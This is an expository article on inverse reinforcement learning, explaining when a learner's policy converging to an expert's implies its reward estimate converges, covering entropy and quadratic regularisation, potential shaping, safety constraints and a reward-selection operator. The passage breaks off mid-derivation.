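# Recovering reward functions from learned policies in inverse reinforcement learning: when convergence of the policy implies convergence of the reward

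## Background: policies, rewards and regularised decision problems

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward from a record of its actions, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a designer fixes the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the inverse problem to the control theorist Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the cost function behind it, and to economists who inferred utilities from choices in the 1970s. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, lists present-day users including labour economists who want to infer the utility behind workers' job choices, and engineers who want a reward that reproduces an expert pilot's helicopter flying.

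A commuter chooses each morning between a motorway and a back road, and takes the motorway on 80 per cent of mornings. A learning algorithm fitted to this record takes the motorway with probability 0.70, then 0.78, then 0.798 over successive rounds, approaching the commuter's behaviour. The algorithm also estimates the reward of each road. Under a standard model of choice, the softmax derived below, the two estimated rewards must differ by log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 in the first of these rounds, then by 1.27 and 1.37, approaching log 4 = 1.39. But the choice probabilities determine only this difference. If the algorithm also added 1 to both rewards in every round, it would reproduce the commuter's choices just as well, but its estimates would grow without limit. Even if the estimates converge, they may converge to 0 and −1.39 when the commuter's rewards are 3 and 1.61. The question is therefore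 whether a learner's reward estimate approaches a limit when its policy approaches the expert's, and whether that limit is the expert's reward.

### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The usual model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law P(s′|s, a) giving the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1. A policy π is a rule giving the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The agent's discounted return is

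r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + …

so that with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

The forward problem is to find the policy with the largest expected return under a given reward. The inverse problem is to find a reward that makes an expert's policy, written π_E, optimal. Theorists usually assume that the learner knows the transition law and γ. In practice the learner has demonstrations rather than π_E itself. Estimating π_E from them is a separate task from inferring a reward, and in a small problem it can be done by counting. Cao and colleagues note that the fraction of visits to state s on which the expert chose action a converges to π_E(a|s) with probability one, provided the expert keeps returning to every state.

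Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward can in principle carry over to new dynamics, whereas a cloned policy is tied to those in which the expert acted. The reward is therefore worth recovering even though counting already gives the policy. If roadworks double the length of the motorway journey, a correct account of how the commuter trades time against comfort is a better guide to their next choice than the old figure of 80 per cent. Cao and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion from the Lucas critique, the argument in economics that people's decision rules change whenever the rules around them change. To predict behaviour in a changed setting, an observer needs the specific reward the agent faces, because a reward that merely fits the old behaviour may not be enough.

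Without further constraints, the inverse problem has useless solutions. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any expert's behaviour. The forward problem also causes difficulty, because an optimal agent typically uses a single action in each state and switches abruptly when another becomes better. If two actions are worth 1.00 and 1.01, the agent always takes the second. If the first action's value rises to 1.02, the agent always takes the first. An observer therefore cannot tell from the agent's choices whether the margin is 0.01 or 100.

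### The regularised objective

Regularisation deals with both troubles by subtracting from the reward a penalty on lopsided action probabilities. The regulariser Ω is a convex function of the action probabilities in a state, and the agent now maximises

J_Ω(π, r) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) − Ω(π(·|s_t)) ) ],

where π(·|s) stands for the whole list of action probabilities in state s. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, worked out the theory for strongly convex Ω (a condition defined below) and proved that exactly one policy is optimal. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rest their treatment of the inverse problem on this uniqueness, since it disposes of the constant reward. With nothing to gain from any action, the agent simply minimises Ω, so a constant reward now accounts for one policy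 only.

Two regularisers will serve throughout. The commoner is the negative Shannon entropy,

Ω(p) = Σ_a p(a) log p(a),

and the other is the quadratic,

Ω(p) = ½‖p‖² = ½ Σ_a p(a)².

With two actions, the entropy version rises from −0.69 at an even split to 0 when the agent always takes one action, and the quadratic rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Both are smallest at the even split, so a constant reward can explain only an expert who picks each action with equal probability. Some authors write the quadratic as ½(‖p‖² − 1) and call it negative Tsallis entropy; the extra constant does not affect the policy. Many also multiply Ω by a weight λ, and a larger λ makes the agent's choices closer to uniform. Here λ is 1 unless stated otherwise.

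The penalty reduces the agent's ordinary return. Geist and colleagues bound this loss by the range of Ω divided by 1 − γ, which is 0.69/0.1 = 6.9 for entropy regularisation with two actions and γ = 0.9. This bound is loose if rewards lie between 0 and 1, since the return is then at most 10.

Dynamic discrete choice models in economics produce the same behaviour without assuming that a human expert incurs such a penalty, which may seem an odd assumption. In these models, the agent maximises plain return, but at each step every option carries a random bonus or deduction that only the agent can see. Kang proves that if these shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a standard model of extreme values) with mean zero and unit scale, the economists' model and the entropy model with λ = 1 give the same policy and the same distribution over observed histories, so no amount of behavioural data could distinguish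 them. Both models depend on the substantial assumption that the observer knows the form of the randomness.

### From action values to a policy

The value function v(s) is the regularised return an optimal agent expects from state s. The action value q(s, a) is what the agent expects if it takes action a first:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)].

In any one state the agent then has a small problem to solve: choose probabilities p that maximise expected action value minus Ω(p). The best attainable result is the convex conjugate of Ω,

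Ω*(q) = max over p of { Σ_a p(a) q(a) − Ω(p) },

so v(s) = Ω*(q(s, ·)). Its gradient is the maximising p itself. To see this, raise q(a) by a tiny amount δ. The agent gains δ on the fraction p(a) of occasions when it takes action a, and whatever readjustment it then makes to p adds only a term of order δ², because p was already at the maximum. The slope of Ω* in the direction of action a is therefore p(a), and in every state

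π(·|s) = ∇Ω*(q(s, ·)).

Geist and colleagues show that substituting v into the formula for q, then q into the formula for v, shrinks any error by a factor of γ each time. These equations therefore have one solution, so the forward problem has one answer.

For the entropy the map has a familiar form. Maximising subject to the probabilities summing to one gives the condition q(a) − log p(a) − 1 − η = 0, where the number η enforces the constraint. Hence p(a) is proportional to exp(q(a)), which is the softmax rule:

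π(a|s) = exp(q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(q(s, b)).

Putting this back into the maximum gives Ω*(q) = log Σ_a exp(q(a)), a smoothed version of the largest action value. If two actions have values 1 and 0, the conjugate is log(e + 1) = 1.31 and its gradient is the policy (0.73, 0.27).

For the quadratic with two actions whose values differ by d, the better action gets probability (1 + d)/2, capped at 1. The version for any number of actions is called sparsemax because it can give poor actions a probability of exactly zero. Both results depend on restricting p to probability distributions. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives ½‖v‖² as the conjugate of ½‖u‖² over the whole space, and its gradient is v, which is seldom a probability distribution.

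| Difference in action value | Probability of the better action, entropy | Probability of the better action, quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1 |

Inferring the reward differences in the left-hand column from the probabilities is a small example of the inverse problem. The commuter's 80 per cent implies a difference of 1.39 under the entropy but only 0.6 under the quadratic, so the inferred reward depends on which regulariser the observer assumes. Always taking the motorway would be consistent with any difference of 1 or more under the quadratic, but with no finite difference under the entropy. This is because the entropy is steep, meaning that its gradient, log p(a) + 1, grows without bound in magnitude as any action probability approaches zero. The quadratic's gradient, p, stays bounded, so an optimal policy can give some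 actions zero probability.

Adding the same number to every action value in a state raises Ω* by that number and does not change the policy, so at most the differences between action values can be recovered from the policy. In the commuter's case these are also differences in reward, because both roads lead to the same state the next morning. If the motorway instead left the car short of fuel, in a state worth 1 less than the alternative, then with γ = 0.9 the reward difference would have to be 1.39 + 0.9 = 2.29 to give the same 80 per cent probability of choosing the motorway. Cao and colleagues regard separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning.

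### Divergence, strong convexity and strong smoothness

Talk of one policy approaching another calls for a measure of how far apart they are. The Bregman divergence is the gap between Ω at one distribution and its linear approximation taken at another:

D_Ω(p‖p′) = Ω(p) − Ω(p′) − ⟨∇Ω(p′), p − p′⟩,

where the angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. For a strictly convex Ω it is positive unless p and p′ are equal. When Ω is the negative Shannon entropy it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and when Ω is the quadratic it is ½‖p − p′‖². Between the algorithm's first guess (0.7, 0.3) and the commuter's (0.8, 0.2) these come to 0.028 and 0.010. Order matters in general: exchange the two distributions and the KL figure falls to 0.026.

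Strong convexity and strong smoothness are a floor and a ceiling on this divergence. Ω is strongly convex with constant ω > 0 if

D_Ω(p‖p′) ≥ (ω/2)‖p − p′‖²,

which means that it curves upward at least as much as a quadratic. It is strongly smooth with constant L if

D_Ω(p‖p′) ≤ (L/2)‖p − p′‖²,

or equivalently if its gradient changes by at most L times the change in its argument. The quadratic meets both conditions exactly, with ω = L = 1. The entropy meets the floor with ω = 1, even when the distance is the sum of absolute differences: in the example just given, 0.028 exceeds ½ × 0.2² = 0.020. It has no ceiling over the full range of probabilities. Compare an even split with a policy that takes one of two actions with probability ε. The divergence of the first from the second is 1.6 when ε is one in a hundred and 6.2 when ε is one in a million, and it goes on growing, while the sum of absolute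 differences never exceeds 1.

Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari (2009) state in *Regularization Techniques for Learning with Matrices* that a closed convex function is strongly convex with constant ω exactly when its conjugate is strongly smooth with constant 1/ω, where distances on the conjugate's side are measured in the dual norm. Since the policy is ∇Ω*(q), a small change in action values makes only a small change in the policy when the regulariser is strongly convex. With the entropy as regulariser, raising one of two equal action values by 0.4 increases that action's probability from 0.50 to 0.60.

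Inverse reinforcement learning works back from the policy to the action values, so it depends on the gradient of Ω itself. With the entropy regulariser, moving a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the implied difference in action value by 0.04, while moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes the difference by 0.70. With the quadratic regulariser, both moves change it by 0.02.

### Three claims about convergence

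Suppose an algorithm produces policies π_1, π_2, … and reward estimates r_1, r_2, …, while the expert in fact pursues a reward r_E. Three claims are easy to run together:

- *Policy convergence*: π_t(·|s) approaches π_E(·|s) in every state.
- *Reward convergence*: r_t approaches some fixed reward.
- *Reward recovery*: that fixed reward is r_E.

If the rewards converge, their optimal policies also converge, because the map from rewards to policies is continuous when Ω is strongly convex. The converse does not hold in general, as we saw with the algorithm that adds 1 to both roads on every round. The same doubt applies to practical methods such as GAIL and AIRL. These adversarial methods train a classifier to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's and use its output as a training signal for the learner. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few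 Regressions* (2025), such methods imitate well and estimate the expert's policy well, but they generally do not identify the correct reward without stronger assumptions, such as that the reward depends only on the state.

Reward convergence is a reasonable aim even without recovering the expert's true reward. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) first estimate the expert's policy by penalised maximum likelihood, then use a least-squares rule to pick one reward from those compatible with it. This gives the estimate a definite target, and they prove how fast the estimate converges to it. They call the target a canonical representative because many rewards can be compatible with the same policy, even though entropy makes the policy unique for a given reward.

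A reward can reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly and still be the negative of the expert's reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give an example in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The expert earns 1 for every step in state 1 and nothing in state 0, and the environment moves to state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the action. Because actions make no difference, an expert with entropy regularisation chooses them at random. An agent that loses 1 for every step in state 1 would also choose at random. A learner that infers this negated reward therefore matches the expert exactly, and its estimate can be arbitrarily stable. But in an environment where actions do control movement, the learner will tend to avoid the state the expert wants to be in. Milder versions of this problem are the norm because, as Villin and colleagues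 note, demonstrations from one fixed environment identify the reward only in part.

The claim that rewards converge when the regulariser Ω is strongly smooth comes from Han, Kim and colleagues (2022). In an appendix to *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they remark in passing that convergence of the rewards associated with their algorithm's policies is "reasonable when Ω is strongly smooth". Their convergence theorems are about the policies.

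## Which rewards produce the same policy

Once a learner's policy matches the expert's, whether its reward estimates converge depends on the size and shape of the set of rewards compatible with that policy. Without regularisation, this set is so large that the expert's behaviour hardly narrows down the reward. Entropy regularisation shrinks the set to an affine subspace with one free parameter per state. Quadratic regularisation only sometimes shrinks it as much.

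### Without regularisation

Take an environment with two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which always do what their names suggest, and let γ = 0.9. Suppose that an expert who maximises plain return stays in state 1 and switches out of state 2. State 1 is then worth 10 r(1, stay) to the expert, and state 2 is worth r(2, switch) + 9 r(1, stay). The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays, which comes to two inequalities:

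1.9 r(1, stay) ≥ r(1, switch) + 0.9 r(2, switch)

0.9 r(1, stay) + 0.1 r(2, switch) ≥ r(2, stay)

The observer learns nothing else about the four rewards. Any constant reward satisfies both inequalities with equality, so it makes every policy optimal. Multiplying a solution by any positive number gives another solution, and so does lowering r(1, switch) by any amount. Cao and colleagues credit Kalman with the underlying observation that, in an unregularised problem, the observer knows only that the expert's actions maximise the action value, and other actions may maximise it too. So the observer learns how the actions rank but not how much their values differ.

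Cao and colleagues also construct compatible rewards by giving any positive amount to the observed action in each state and zero to every other action. This works if the amount is the same in every state, but it can fail if the amounts differ. If staying in state 1 earns 1 and switching out of state 2 earns 100, the first inequality becomes 1.9 ≥ 90, which is false. The agent earns more by going back and forth between the states, collecting 100 on every second step, than by staying in state 1 as the expert does. The expert's action in one state therefore also constrains the rewards in other states, though only through inequalities.

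### Entropy regularisation leaves one free number per state

An expert with entropy regularisation uses every action, and the probabilities give the exact differences between action values. Inequalities become equations, and Cao and colleagues solve them completely. Their Theorem 1 concerns any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. For each such pair there is exactly one reward under which π is the optimal policy and v is the value function:

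r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where the expectation is over the next state s′ after action a in state s.

One half of the proof is a rearrangement. With weight λ on the entropy, the softmax rule is λ log π(a|s) = q(s, a) − v(s), where the action value q(s, a) is r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)]. Solving for r gives r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)], so every reward compatible with π has this form, where v is that reward's own value function.

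The other half shows that v really is arbitrary. Choose any v, build the reward from the formula, and try v as a solution of the equation for the value function:

λ log Σ_a exp( (r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)]) / λ ) = λ log Σ_a π(a|s) exp( v(s)/λ ) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to one. So v satisfies the equation. We saw in the background that this equation has only one solution, so v is the value function, and the softmax rule then returns π. Cao and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering the gap between the true value function and v. In the state where the gap is largest, they show that it is at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive. By the same reasoning the smallest gap cannot be negative, which leaves a gap of zero everywhere.

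Counting unknowns helps explain this result. With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward consists of |S| × |A| numbers. The policy provides only |A| − 1 independent numbers per state, because the action probabilities sum to 1. This leaves |S| numbers free, which by the theorem are the values v(s). In the two-state environment, the reward has four unknowns and the policy provides two equations. A grid of 36 cells with four moves has 144 unknown rewards, and the policy determines 108 combinations of them, leaving 36 free.

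More demonstrations do not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly. Kang stresses this point and credits the result both to Cao and colleagues and to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who had a version of it nearly two decades earlier. The freedom to choose v does not depend on an infinite horizon either. If the problem ends after a fixed number of steps and rewards may change over time, Cao and colleagues find that the observer can choose v separately for every state at every step before the end. At the end, a known terminal reward fixes v.

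The formula also shows that the scale of the recovered reward depends on λ, which the theorem treats as known. If λ, r and v all double, the policy stays the same. An observer who assumes λ = 1 when the expert's λ is 2 will therefore infer rewards that are half the right size, even after allowing for the choice of v.

### Potential shaping

Any two rewards compatible with the same policy differ by an amount of the form

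v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

for some function v. Adding such an amount to a reward is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the idea as inflating the reward in the current period and decreasing it in the next, which makes no difference in the long run. Along any sequence of states, the added amounts have the discounted total

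v(s_0) − γ v(s_1) + γ v(s_1) − γ² v(s_2) + γ² v(s_2) − … = v(s_0)

once we average over the randomness in the transitions. Everything cancels except the value of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. Shaping therefore raises the return of every policy by the same number and leaves their ranking alone. Adding a constant to all rewards is the special case in which v is the same in every state.

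Suppose an expert in the two-state environment stays in state 1 with probability 0.8 and picks either action with equal probability in state 2. With λ = 1 and v = 0, the formula gives the reward log π(a|s). If instead v = (0, 10), state 2 is worth 10 more than state 1.

| State and action | Probability | Reward with v = (0, 0) | Shaping | Reward with v = (0, 10) | Action value with v = (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
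| 1, stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| 1, switch | 0.2 | −1.61 | −9 | −10.61 | −1.61 |
| 2, stay | 0.5 | −0.69 | +1 | 0.31 | 9.31 |
| 2, switch | 0.5 | −0.69 | +10 | 9.31 | 9.31 |

Shaping changes the reward for switching out of state 1, which leads to state 2, by 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9. It changes the reward for staying in state 2 by 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that shaping always moves all the action values in a state by the same amount. The gaps between them therefore stay at 1.39 in state 1 and zero in state 2, and the policy is unchanged.

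The cancellation can be checked by hand. An agent that starts in state 2 and stays there forever collects an extra 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it switches to state 1 immediately and stays there, it collects an extra 10 for the switch and nothing afterwards. If it stays in state 2 for one step and then switches, it collects an extra 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

Yet the two rewards describe the expert's preferences very differently. Under the first, the rewards for any two actions differ by at most 1.39. Under the second, the expert receives a large negative reward for entering state 2 and a large positive reward for leaving it. A learning algorithm could move v from (0, 10) to (0, 20) to (0, 30) and so on in successive rounds, matching the expert's policy exactly each time while three of its four reward estimates diverged. This drift is more serious than the one in the commuter example, where the algorithm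 only added a constant and so preserved the differences between rewards.

One response is to choose a single reward from the set by a fixed rule. Another is to measure the distance between rewards in a way that ignores shaping. In their 2024 paper on transferability, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define this distance as the smallest that any shaping can leave between two rewards. The two rewards in the table are 13.5 apart in Euclidean distance but 0 apart under this definition.

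Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping never changes the optimal policy, and their result needs no regularisation. Cao and colleagues' result is stronger because it adds the converse, that two rewards with the same optimal policy must differ by shaping, when the policy is entropy-regularised. They point out that, without regularisation, shaping does not account for every reward that produces a given policy in a given environment. In the inequalities above, for example, lowering r(1, switch) alone leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but in general it is not a form of shaping.

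This converse also holds well beyond small tables of states and actions. Belomestny and colleagues prove it when v can be any function whose square has a finite average under the expert's long-run distribution of states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives the most general version, which allows infinitely many states and actions over a finite horizon. It characterises shaping through the advantage, which is the value of taking an action minus the value of following the policy. A change in reward is shaping exactly when, used as the only reward and without regularisation, it gives every action zero advantage under every policy. For instance, if the shaping terms in the table are the only reward, an agent in state 1 gets 0 by staying there and −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0 by switching, so neither action is better.

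In these larger spaces, the reward is also ambiguous at state-action pairs that the agent visits with probability zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two rewards produce the same distribution over observed histories if and only if they differ by shaping plus a change confined to such pairs. Under entropy regularisation, every optimal policy misses the same pairs whatever the reward, so the missed pairs depend on the environment and we learn nothing from them about the expert's preferences. For example, if no route leads from the starting states to some region, the rewards there can be anything. If actions are steering angles, the reward at one exact angle can also be anything, though this is harmless in practice.

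Some authors also let the reward depend on the next state, writing r(s, a, s′). The agent chooses its action before it knows s′, so only the reward's average over next states affects its choice. In the two-state environment, such a reward has eight entries but behaviour depends on only four averages, so there are ways to change the reward without changing the policy beyond those that shaping allows.

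### The general result

The argument for entropy relied on a logarithm, which is finite only when every action has positive probability. For regularisers that allow zero probabilities, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a characterisation that covers any convex regulariser, including none at all. They describe behaviour by its occupancy measure μ(s, a), the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair, scaled so that the frequencies sum to one. The agent's problem is then to maximise

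⟨r, μ⟩ − f(μ)

over the feasible occupancy measures, where f(μ) is the average of Ω(π(·|s)) over the states the agent visits. The advantage of this description is that the reward enters linearly. A feasible μ has no negative entries and respects the transition law, so that the agent arrives in each state as often as its earlier moves imply. There may also be safety constraints, which are upper limits on the average of some cost, such as the share of time spent in a dangerous area.

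Their Theorem 4.5 states that an occupancy measure μ is optimal for a reward r exactly when

r = g + h, with g in the subdifferential of f at μ and h in the normal cone at μ.

The subdifferential is the set of slopes of f at μ. Where f is differentiable, it contains only the gradient. The normal cone is the set of all h for which ⟨h, μ′ − μ⟩ ≤ 0 for every feasible μ′. These are the rewards for which μ would be optimal without regularisation. The theorem thus splits each compatible reward into a part that balances the regulariser and a part for which μ is already optimal.

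It is easy to see that every such sum is compatible. For any other feasible μ′,

⟨r, μ′ − μ⟩ = ⟨g, μ′ − μ⟩ + ⟨h, μ′ − μ⟩ ≤ f(μ′) − f(μ),

since a slope of a convex function never overestimates its rise, and the term in h is at most zero. So moving from μ to μ′ adds no more reward than it adds penalty. For the reverse direction, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a standard theorem of convex analysis, which lets them separate the slopes of f from the effect of the constraints. This step requires some feasible behaviour that visits every state-action pair and keeps within the safety limits with room to spare.

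They then work out what the normal cone contains:

- *Potential shaping*, in either direction and for every μ. By the cancellation above, a shaping term has the same total under every feasible occupancy measure, so it is perpendicular to the feasible set.
- *A lower reward for any state-action pair that the expert never visits.* The expert already avoids the pair, and making it worse changes nothing. Raising its reward might change the expert's behaviour, so this freedom runs in one direction only.
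- *A higher reward for whatever an active safety constraint limits.* The expert is already at the limit and cannot do more of it.

Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues is a special case. Under entropy regularisation with no safety constraints, the expert visits every state-action pair it can reach, and the gradient of f is λ log π(a|s). The compatible rewards are this gradient plus shaping, which is their formula. With no regulariser, f and its gradient are zero, and the compatible rewards are the whole normal cone, which is the system of inequalities we began with.

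### A true reward of (0, 2)

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use an example with one state and two actions, whose true rewards are 0 and 2, to illustrate the difference between regularisers. With one state, shaping can only add the same constant to both rewards, so an observer can recover no more than the gap between them, which is 2.

With entropy regularisation, the expert's policy is (0.12, 0.88), and the gradient of the regulariser at this policy is (−1.13, 0.87). The rewards compatible with the policy are those obtained by adding the same constant to both entries of this gradient. The second action's reward is therefore always 2 higher than the first's, and adding 1.13 gives the true reward, (0, 2).

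With the quadratic regulariser, a gap of 1 is enough to make the first action's probability zero, so the expert's policy is (0, 1). The regulariser's gradient at this policy is also (0, 1). The observer may add any constant to both rewards, and may also lower the first reward by any amount, since the expert never takes that action. The compatible rewards are therefore all those with a gap of at least 1, which include the true gap of 2 but also gaps of 1.01 and 500.

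| Regulariser | Expert's policy | Gaps in reward that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | 0 or more |
| Quadratic | (0, 1) | 1 or more |
| Entropy | (0.12, 0.88) | 2 only |

Like entropy, the quadratic regulariser gives each reward a unique optimal policy, so this uniqueness does not guarantee that the policy identifies the reward. A learner could keep the policy (0, 1) in every round while its estimate of the reward gap grew from 1 to 10 to 100. Fixing the constant added to all rewards would not stop this drift, because the policy does not determine the gap.

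### Why steepness leaves only shaping

The two regularisers differ in whether they can make an agent avoid a bad action entirely. Suppose the better of two actions is worth d more than the other, and the agent moves a small probability ε to the worse one. This lowers expected action value by dε. Under entropy regularisation, it also reduces the penalty by at least ε log(1/ε), which exceeds dε whenever ε is smaller than e^(−d). The agent therefore takes the worse action with some positive probability, however large d is. Under the quadratic regulariser, the same move reduces the penalty by ε − ε², which is less than ε, so the agent never takes the worse action if d is 1 or more.

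Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that when the regulariser f is steep, meaning its gradient is unbounded near the edge of the feasible set, no reward makes it optimal to leave out a state-action pair. The slope of f is not finite at the edge, so a finite reward cannot balance it. Since every action is used, there is no unused action whose reward could be lowered without affecting the optimal policy. Inside the feasible set f has a single gradient, so without active safety constraints the compatible rewards are that gradient plus potential shaping. Negative Shannon entropy is steep, as is the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy that gives every action positive probability, but the quadratic regulariser is not.

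With a steep regulariser, an optimal policy always uses every action in every state. The quadratic regulariser doesn't guarantee this, but if the expert happens to use every action in every state, no non-negativity constraint is active and the same theorem identifies the reward up to shaping. For example, if the commuter takes the motorway on 80 per cent of mornings, the quadratic implies a reward gap of exactly 0.6. Identification can fail only when the expert drops an action altogether, and under the quadratic, whether that happens depends on rewards that the observer does not know beforehand.

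No regulariser can be both steep and strongly smooth over the full range of policies, because strong smoothness keeps the gradient bounded. Strong smoothness should ensure that the reward converges when the policy does, but it also means that experts can leave some actions unused, and the observer can bound the rewards of those actions only from above.

### Active safety constraints

Even a steep regulariser does not help recover the reward if the expert's policy is at a limit unrelated to action probabilities reaching zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour return to the true reward (0, 2) with entropy regularisation, but forbid the expert from taking the second action more than 75 per cent of the time. An unconstrained expert would take it 88 per cent of the time, so the limit binds and the policy is (0.25, 0.75).

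An observer who knows about the limit can conclude that the gap is at least log 3 (about 1.10), since any larger gap would also push the expert to the limit. An observer who doesn't know about it will infer a gap of exactly log 3, and every reward this observer considers compatible is wrong. The observer's predictions stay correct while the limit is in place. If the limit is lifted, the observer will predict that the expert still takes the second action 75 per cent of the time, but the expert will take it 88 per cent of the time.

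Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under strictly convex regularisation, a constrained expert always behaves exactly like an unconstrained expert whose reward is the original minus some multiple of each cost. In the example, this subtracts 0.90 from the reward for the second action. A sufficiently flexible learner can therefore ignore the constraints, fit the behaviour and recover the reduced reward.

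They measured the consequences in a grid of 36 cells with four moves, each of which succeeded 90 per cent of the time. The expert earned 0.5 per step in two of the cells and could spend at most 2 per cent of its discounted time in each of two forbidden zones. The learners were given the expert's exact occupancy measure, so there was no sampling error, and they could assign any reward to any cell. The table gives the sum of the absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures, which can be at most 2.

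| Learner | Error with the constraints in place | Error after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the constraints into account | 0.0000017 | 0.021 |
| Ignores the constraints | 0.0093 | 0.28 |

The learner that ignored the constraints imitated the expert to within 0.01, but its error grew thirtyfold once the zones were open. Taking the constraints into account only partly prevented this, since that learner's error also rose. Some ambiguity remained here even when the reward depended only on the cell. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour removed that ambiguity by allowing non-zero rewards only in the 20 boundary cells.

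## How a single reward is selected

Suppose an algorithm has learned the exact policy of the expert in the two-state environment, who stays in state 1 with probability 0.8 and picks either action with equal probability in state 2. In odd-numbered rounds the algorithm outputs the reward with v = (0, 0), and in even-numbered rounds it outputs the shaped version with v = (0, 10). Its estimate of the reward for switching out of state 2 therefore alternates between −0.69 and 9.31 and never converges, even though the policy has converged.

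No property of the regulariser Ω can prevent this. Jeon and colleagues prove that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any strongly convex Ω, however smooth or steep. Limiting the size of the rewards would not help either, because the two estimates here never grow. Convergence of the policy can imply convergence of the reward only if the algorithm reports one particular reward for each policy.

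### The reward operator

Jeon and colleagues give a formula for such a reward. Writing π_s for the list of action probabilities in state s, it is

ψ_π(s, a) = ∇Ω(π_s)(a) − ⟨π_s, ∇Ω(π_s)⟩ + Ω(π_s).

To see where it comes from, consider an agent that receives this reward but chooses actions in state s with some other probabilities p. Its average reward there is

Σ_a p(a) ψ_π(s, a) = Ω(π_s) + ⟨∇Ω(π_s), p − π_s⟩,

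which is the linear approximation to Ω(p) taken at π_s. The agent also pays the penalty Ω(p). The approximation minus the penalty is −D_Ω(p‖π_s), the negative of the Bregman divergence. Adding up over time, a policy π′ has the regularised return

J_Ω(π′, ψ_π) = −E_π′[ Σ_t γ^t D_Ω(π′(·|s_t)‖π(·|s_t)) ].

Regularised reinforcement learning with the reward ψ_π minimises a discounted sum of divergences to π. A divergence is never negative, so the best possible return is zero, and the agent gets it only by matching π in every state it visits.

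The policy (0.7, 0.3), the algorithm's first guess about the commuter, gives these values:

| | Entropy | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| ∇Ω(π) | (0.643, −0.204) | (0.7, 0.3) |
| ⟨π, ∇Ω(π)⟩ | 0.389 | 0.58 |
| Ω(π) | −0.611 | 0.29 |
| ψ_π | (−0.357, −1.204) | (0.41, 0.01) |

For the entropy regulariser, ψ_π is always log π. For the quadratic regulariser, it is π(a|s) − ½‖π_s‖². An agent with the quadratic regulariser that takes the motorway on 60 per cent of mornings receives an average reward of 0.6 × 0.41 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.25 and incurs a penalty of 0.26. The reward minus the penalty is −0.01, which matches the formula because it is minus half the squared distance between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.3).

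The selected reward depends on how one writes Ω. Writing the quadratic in its Tsallis form, ½(‖p‖² − 1), lowers every entry of ψ_π by 0.5 but does not change the optimal policies. Once Ω is fixed, ψ_π depends only on the policy, and Ω and its gradient determine whether ψ_π varies continuously with the policy.

Geist and colleagues had already proposed a solution to the inverse problem for general regularisers. They take action values q that produce the expert's policy and set the reward to q(s, a) − γE[Ω*(q(s′, ·))]. This requires knowing the transition law and finding a suitable q. Jeon and colleagues remove the need for the transition law by shaping this reward so that the next-state term cancels. They also avoid having to search for q by noting that q = ∇Ω(π_E) always produces the expert's policy.

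They also use the operator in an adversarial method. Its classifier computes the log-odds that a state-action pair came from the expert as r(s, a) − ψ_π(s, a), where r is the reward estimate and π is the learner's current policy. When the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the best classifier assigns log-odds of zero to every pair they visit, so the reward estimate has a definite target of ψ_π on those pairs.

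### What the operator leaves out

Let r be any reward for which π is optimal, and suppose π gives every action positive probability. In state s, π_s maximises Σ_a p(a) q(s, a) − Ω(p). Moving a little probability from one action to another cannot improve on the maximum in either direction, so q(s, a) − ∇Ω(π_s)(a) must be the same number for every action. Call it η(s). The value of the state is the maximum itself:

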